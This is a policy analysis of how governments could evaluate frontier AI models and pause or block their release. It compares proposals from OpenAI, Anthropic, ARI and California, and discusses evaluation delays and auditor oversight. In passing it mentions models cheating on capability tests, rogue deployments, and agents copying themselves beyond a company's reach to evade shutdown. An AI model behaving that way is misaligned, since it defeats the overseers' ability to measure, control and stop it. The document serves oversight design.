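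Her objection to the deadline, that the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest, is at least as important. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes three evaluations in week six and would finish the other two in week 12, but those two models go on sale in week eight without a completed evaluation. A developer worried about its result would have a reason to submit at a busy time and answer questions slowly.

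Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, and four weeks would be enough in this example. The law should also pause the deadline whenever CAISI is waiting for access or records from the developer. But an extension can't make up for a permanent staff shortage. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the cost of competing for experts to constrain it more than computing power.

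The order in which Congress acts matters too. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks once the full framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws long before CAISI has working tests, which would leave neither system in force.

### For and against a power to block

The case for letting findings block a model is strongest in a slowdown, because a capability ceiling doesn't limit developers if they may exceed it after reading a critical report. Competition also weakens advice, because a company that delays its model to fix a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues more generally that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight.

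However, an assessor with the power to block a release could make mistakes or abuse that power. Tests of frontier models are still so poor that METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. An assessor with a veto would have had to choose one of those methods to decide whether to block the model. OpenAI wants many sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of every release is valuable.

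The federal government's conduct in 2026 shows why people worry about abuse. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to see a coherent strategy behind the government's increasingly drastic use of power over AI companies, especially Anthropic. In August the policy group ARI complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it hadn't specified. Companies can't comply with criteria they haven't seen, and nobody can tell whether officials apply them equally.

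A veto would also change the assessor's job. If a harsh sentence in her report could cost a company billions, its lawyers would dispute the wording, and she might soften findings she wasn't ready to defend in court. It is safer for her to establish the facts and for an official who answers to the public to decide whether to order a stop.

An official doesn't need to be sure that a model is dangerous before she delays it. Suppose a one-month hold costs $1 billion in lost sales and benefits, a dangerous release would do $100 billion of damage, and a month is long enough to prevent that damage half the time. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the hold is worth its cost when

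*p* × 0.5 × $100 billion > $1 billion,

so when *p* is above 2 percent. If the damage would be only $10 billion, *p* has to be above 20 percent. These figures are invented, and real officials would argue about all of them. But they show why a short hold needs much weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

A sensible compromise is to let certain findings start a hold automatically. For example, a finding by the assessor that the filters failed might delay the release for 14 days. Within that time, a named official would have to extend or lift the hold and give written reasons that a court could review. The ceiling needs a stricter rule, under which a model counts as above the ceiling until a current finding shows otherwise. That rule has to cover training and internal use as well as release.

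### Proposals that include a stop

One option Anthropic offers lawmakers is an agency that can act on any of four violations: missing reports, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a developer's models being found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

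Under this approach, a rushed evaluation would be a reason to hold a model back, so a developer would gain nothing by answering slowly. OpenAI's blueprint treats a lack of time in almost the opposite way.

Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court for every remedy and might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk. The second restriction is risky if developers choose their evaluators, because a developer could hire the most lenient qualified firm, and the agency would have no finding to act on even if its own experts were alarmed. The restriction would be more reasonable if the government assigned the evaluators.

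ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* avoids this gap by having government examiners assess every covered developer from the start. They would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework (*compliance assurance*) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (*adequacy assurance*). The government could eventually share the compliance work with accredited private firms, but it would never delegate the adequacy work. Checking adequacy would fix the main fault of laws like the one in Illinois, which let developers decide how strict their promises are.

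ARI would require each framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the government disagree over whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt until they resolve the disagreement. For dangers that the standards don't foresee, named senior officials could order an immediate stop to training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period.

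The emergency power is well designed for emergencies, but it wouldn't enforce a ceiling. A model slightly above the ceiling may be months away from causing any harm, so the government would struggle to show that severe harm was imminent. It would instead have to write the ceiling into the ordinary standards. ARI's system would also expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would expire in 2036, four years before the delay in Plan A ends.

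California's recommendations of November 2026 go further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. UA.News adds that officials would need compelling evidence, would have to use the least restrictive effective measure, and would investigate after every order. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop better AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The law would then serve to slow development as well as to test models.

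Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. This matters because an order to stop is useless if agents have copied themselves somewhere the company can't reach. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. None of it is law yet, and it depends on the legislature, which returned on December 7.

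| Proposal | Who assesses | What a bad finding leads to | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI before release; certified private assessors at intervals | Public disclosure and a response from the developer | Only the developer |
| Anthropic | At least one outside evaluator; perhaps the government later | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
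| ARI | The government, later helped by private firms | Penalties, further examination or a halt | Senior officials for 72 hours, longer if they go to court |
| California's recommendations | Licensed private auditors | Unredacted findings go to the state | State officials, subject to court review |

A government buying time could start with ARI's examiners, since there are only about five frontier developers and Khan agrees that government assessment may be quicker to set up at that scale. It could add Anthropic's rule about rushed evaluations and California's shutdown test. OpenAI's duty to publish the developer's response is also worth keeping, because it takes little effort and leaves a record of who ignored which findings.

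### What two months of delay costs

Even strong authority to stop a model is useless if the finding arrives too late. METR published its Frontier Risk Report 64 days after the assessment period ended, while the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 1.3 times, on average, between the end of an assessment and publication.

The report also remains the latest one until its successor appears. If an assessor publishes every six months, the average age of the newest available report is half of that interval plus the delay in publishing:

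| Schedule | Average age of the latest report | Average changes of lead in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, published after 64 days | 155 days | 3.2 |
| Every six months, published immediately | 91 days | 1.9 |
| Every three months, published after 64 days | 110 days | 2.2 |
| Monthly update, published after a week | 22 days | 0.5 |

Faster editing alone would leave officials with a report that is three months old on average. To lower that average substantially, the assessor also has to run assessments more often, which takes more staff.

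A change of lead is only a rough measure of how outdated a report is. The new leader may be barely better than the old one, and a finding that a company's monitoring is weak may stay true for a year. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so a two-month delay used up a good part of the time available to act on its warning.

Continuous access would let an assessor examine a model when staff begin to use it, instead of waiting for the next scheduled period. She could keep one file on each company and spend her time on what had changed. ARI proposes something similar for automated AI research, based on the reports that public companies file for investors. Developers would report every quarter on measures such as the share of computing they devote to autonomous work. They would also report major changes within four business days of discovering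 them. The assessor could use these filings to decide where to look, although developers would write them and initially decide which changes count as major.

Interim warnings would shorten the delay most. ARI would require examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that no existing rule covers. A one-page warning could state what the assessor saw, how confident she is and what she wants the developer to do in the meantime. It would go to the developer and the named official on the same day. The developer could correct factual errors within 48 hours but couldn't delay the warning.

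Some of these warnings will be false alarms, because the assessor will issue them before she has finished checking. The first response should therefore be easy to reverse. An official might stop the company from giving a new model to more staff but let the people already using it continue. The warning could expire after 14 days unless the assessor confirms it. She should also publish how many of her warnings turned out to be wrong, because if none did, she is probably waiting too long to issue them.

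### When qualified assessors disagree

More speed and better access won't settle every dispute. In Plan A's continual-learning episode, American assessors and Chinese regulators can both read the Chinese company's research, so they agree about what it has done. But only the American side wants to ban models that keep learning after release. Any hidden project could also copy the method. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten, and China agrees to a ban if the United States accepts the same one.

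More generally, countries in the scenario ban practices that a majority of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic of *AI 2040* objects that this leaves the decision to the most powerful countries, and contrasts it with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to allow outcomes that a contest of strength would not. Plan A gives both governments better information before they bargain but doesn't change which one prevails, and there is little reason to expect the stronger side to be right about AI safety.

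Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He may be right that openness would improve on the present, but that doesn't answer the objection. In the episode, China gives way and the decision is cautious. With a more reckless American president or a stronger China, the same procedure would have approved the method on identical evidence.

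A fairer procedure would first separate predictions from preferences. The two sides can test the prediction that a model will gain dangerous abilities while it works. They might agree on what rise in test scores would count as failure, then put the model to work at a sealed site for 60 days and repeat the same hacking and biology tests every week. The American assessors would have to accept a limited trial if the scores stayed flat, and the Chinese regulators would have to accept a ban if the scores rose by the agreed amount.

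Some of the disagreement may survive the test. One government may accept a 1 percent chance of disaster for the sake of economic growth while the other refuses, and no assessor can tell them who is right. The governments then need a default. Suppose each side's assessors wrongly object to 10 percent of safe methods and miss 20 percent of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Safe methods banned | Dangerous methods allowed |
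|---|---|---|
| Either side can ban | 19% | 4% |
| Both sides must agree to ban | 1% | 36% |

A plan to buy time should usually let either side pause a method by objecting to it, because a safe method can be resumed later but a disaster can't be undone. A government could abuse this power by objecting to whatever its rival does best. To limit this, a ban should also bind the country that asked for it, as in the episode, and should expire after perhaps a year unless new evidence supports it. Power would still affect the decision, since a strong country could walk out, but the weaker country would no longer have to win an argument to get a pause.

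The critic doubts that any procedure would suit both countries, because one that favours either country will tend to be unacceptable to the other. That is a good reason to agree on the default early, before either government knows which country's company will make the next discovery.

Disputes within one country are easier to settle because somebody already has the authority to do so. Under ARI's plan, a marked difference between two examinations triggers a review. The reviewer should first check whether the assessors saw the same records and tested the same version of the model. If they did and still disagree, the official should publish both opinions and explain her choice.

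### Who supervises the assessors

Assessors whose findings can stop a model need supervision themselves. California's AB 1405 makes a modest start by requiring the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that state law requires for AI systems. An executive order has since moved the registry up to 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

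Registered auditors may not review their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their judgement. They must state what they couldn't examine and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry after giving them a chance to respond.

The law doesn't test auditors' competence. Auditors submit a description of their services, certifications and procedures, and the registry must include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement. Investigations start with a complaint, but a company that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain about it. The auditor's employees may complain, and the law protects them from retaliation. The enacted law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are working on the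 audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

ARI models its proposal for stronger supervision on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator the United States created after Enron. The government would monitor how each private AI auditor performs and inspect its audits, using examiners who still do some of the same work themselves. Inspecting the audits matters more than checking credentials, since a firm with excellent written procedures can ignore them under pressure. The accounting board left companies free to choose and pay their auditors, but ARI would send all fees through a government fund and limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer. In the final phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another.

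ARI also wants both private auditors and government teams to rotate. This stops them from getting too friendly with the company, but each new team needs time to learn how the company works. Rotation is also weak on its own. Gujarat required it before the trial, and false passes were still common. Because few teams are qualified to audit AI, the developer would soon see the same people again. It would be better to rotate the lead auditor every two or three years and keep some of the technical staff.

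ARI would give private auditors some protection from lawsuits while the government examines the same risks, then reduce it once the public depends on their work. This would help new firms start. But a firm that earns $5 million from an audit can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit for more than it can pay adds no deterrence and may even drive careful firms away. Courts should hold auditors liable for skipping tests or hiding results, but not for every harm that a competent audit failed to predict. Losing a licence would probably deter a small firm more than damages it could never pay.

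Government assessors need supervision for the same reasons. ARI would have the Government Accountability Office review each part of the system before that part expires. Nine years is a long time to wait for that review if an examiner is weak, so an outside team should also repeat a few of the government's tests every year.

### Signs that the system is failing

The most obvious warning sign is an auditor who never finds anything. Suppose a competent auditor would find a material problem in 30 percent of audits. The chance of ten clean audits in a row would then be 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. The developers may have improved, so the regulator should repeat two or three of those audits before it accuses anyone. An auditor who reports dozens of trivial faults but never a material one deserves the same scrutiny.

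Developers may also choose lenient firms, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones at random in important cases. A regulator should record every change of auditor and what the previous report found. If four developers each leave an auditor after a bad report and choose at random among three remaining firms, the chance that all four pick the most lenient one is (1/3)^4, or about 1 percent. If they do all pick it, lower fees might be the reason, but fees too low to cover the work are also a warning sign.

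CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The state's experts responded by recommending that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill, and consider having the state assign auditors' work. A regulator should worry more about an assessor who depends on developers' goodwill and denies that it matters than about one who admits the pressure.

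Other signs appear after the audit. The same fault may turn up three years running, or officials may lift every hold on its last day without giving a reason. A public log of each finding, the decision that followed and the number of days between them would reveal both. If the log shows that officials have overruled the assessors in the developer's favour ten times out of ten, the assessors' power to start a hold is only advisory in practice.
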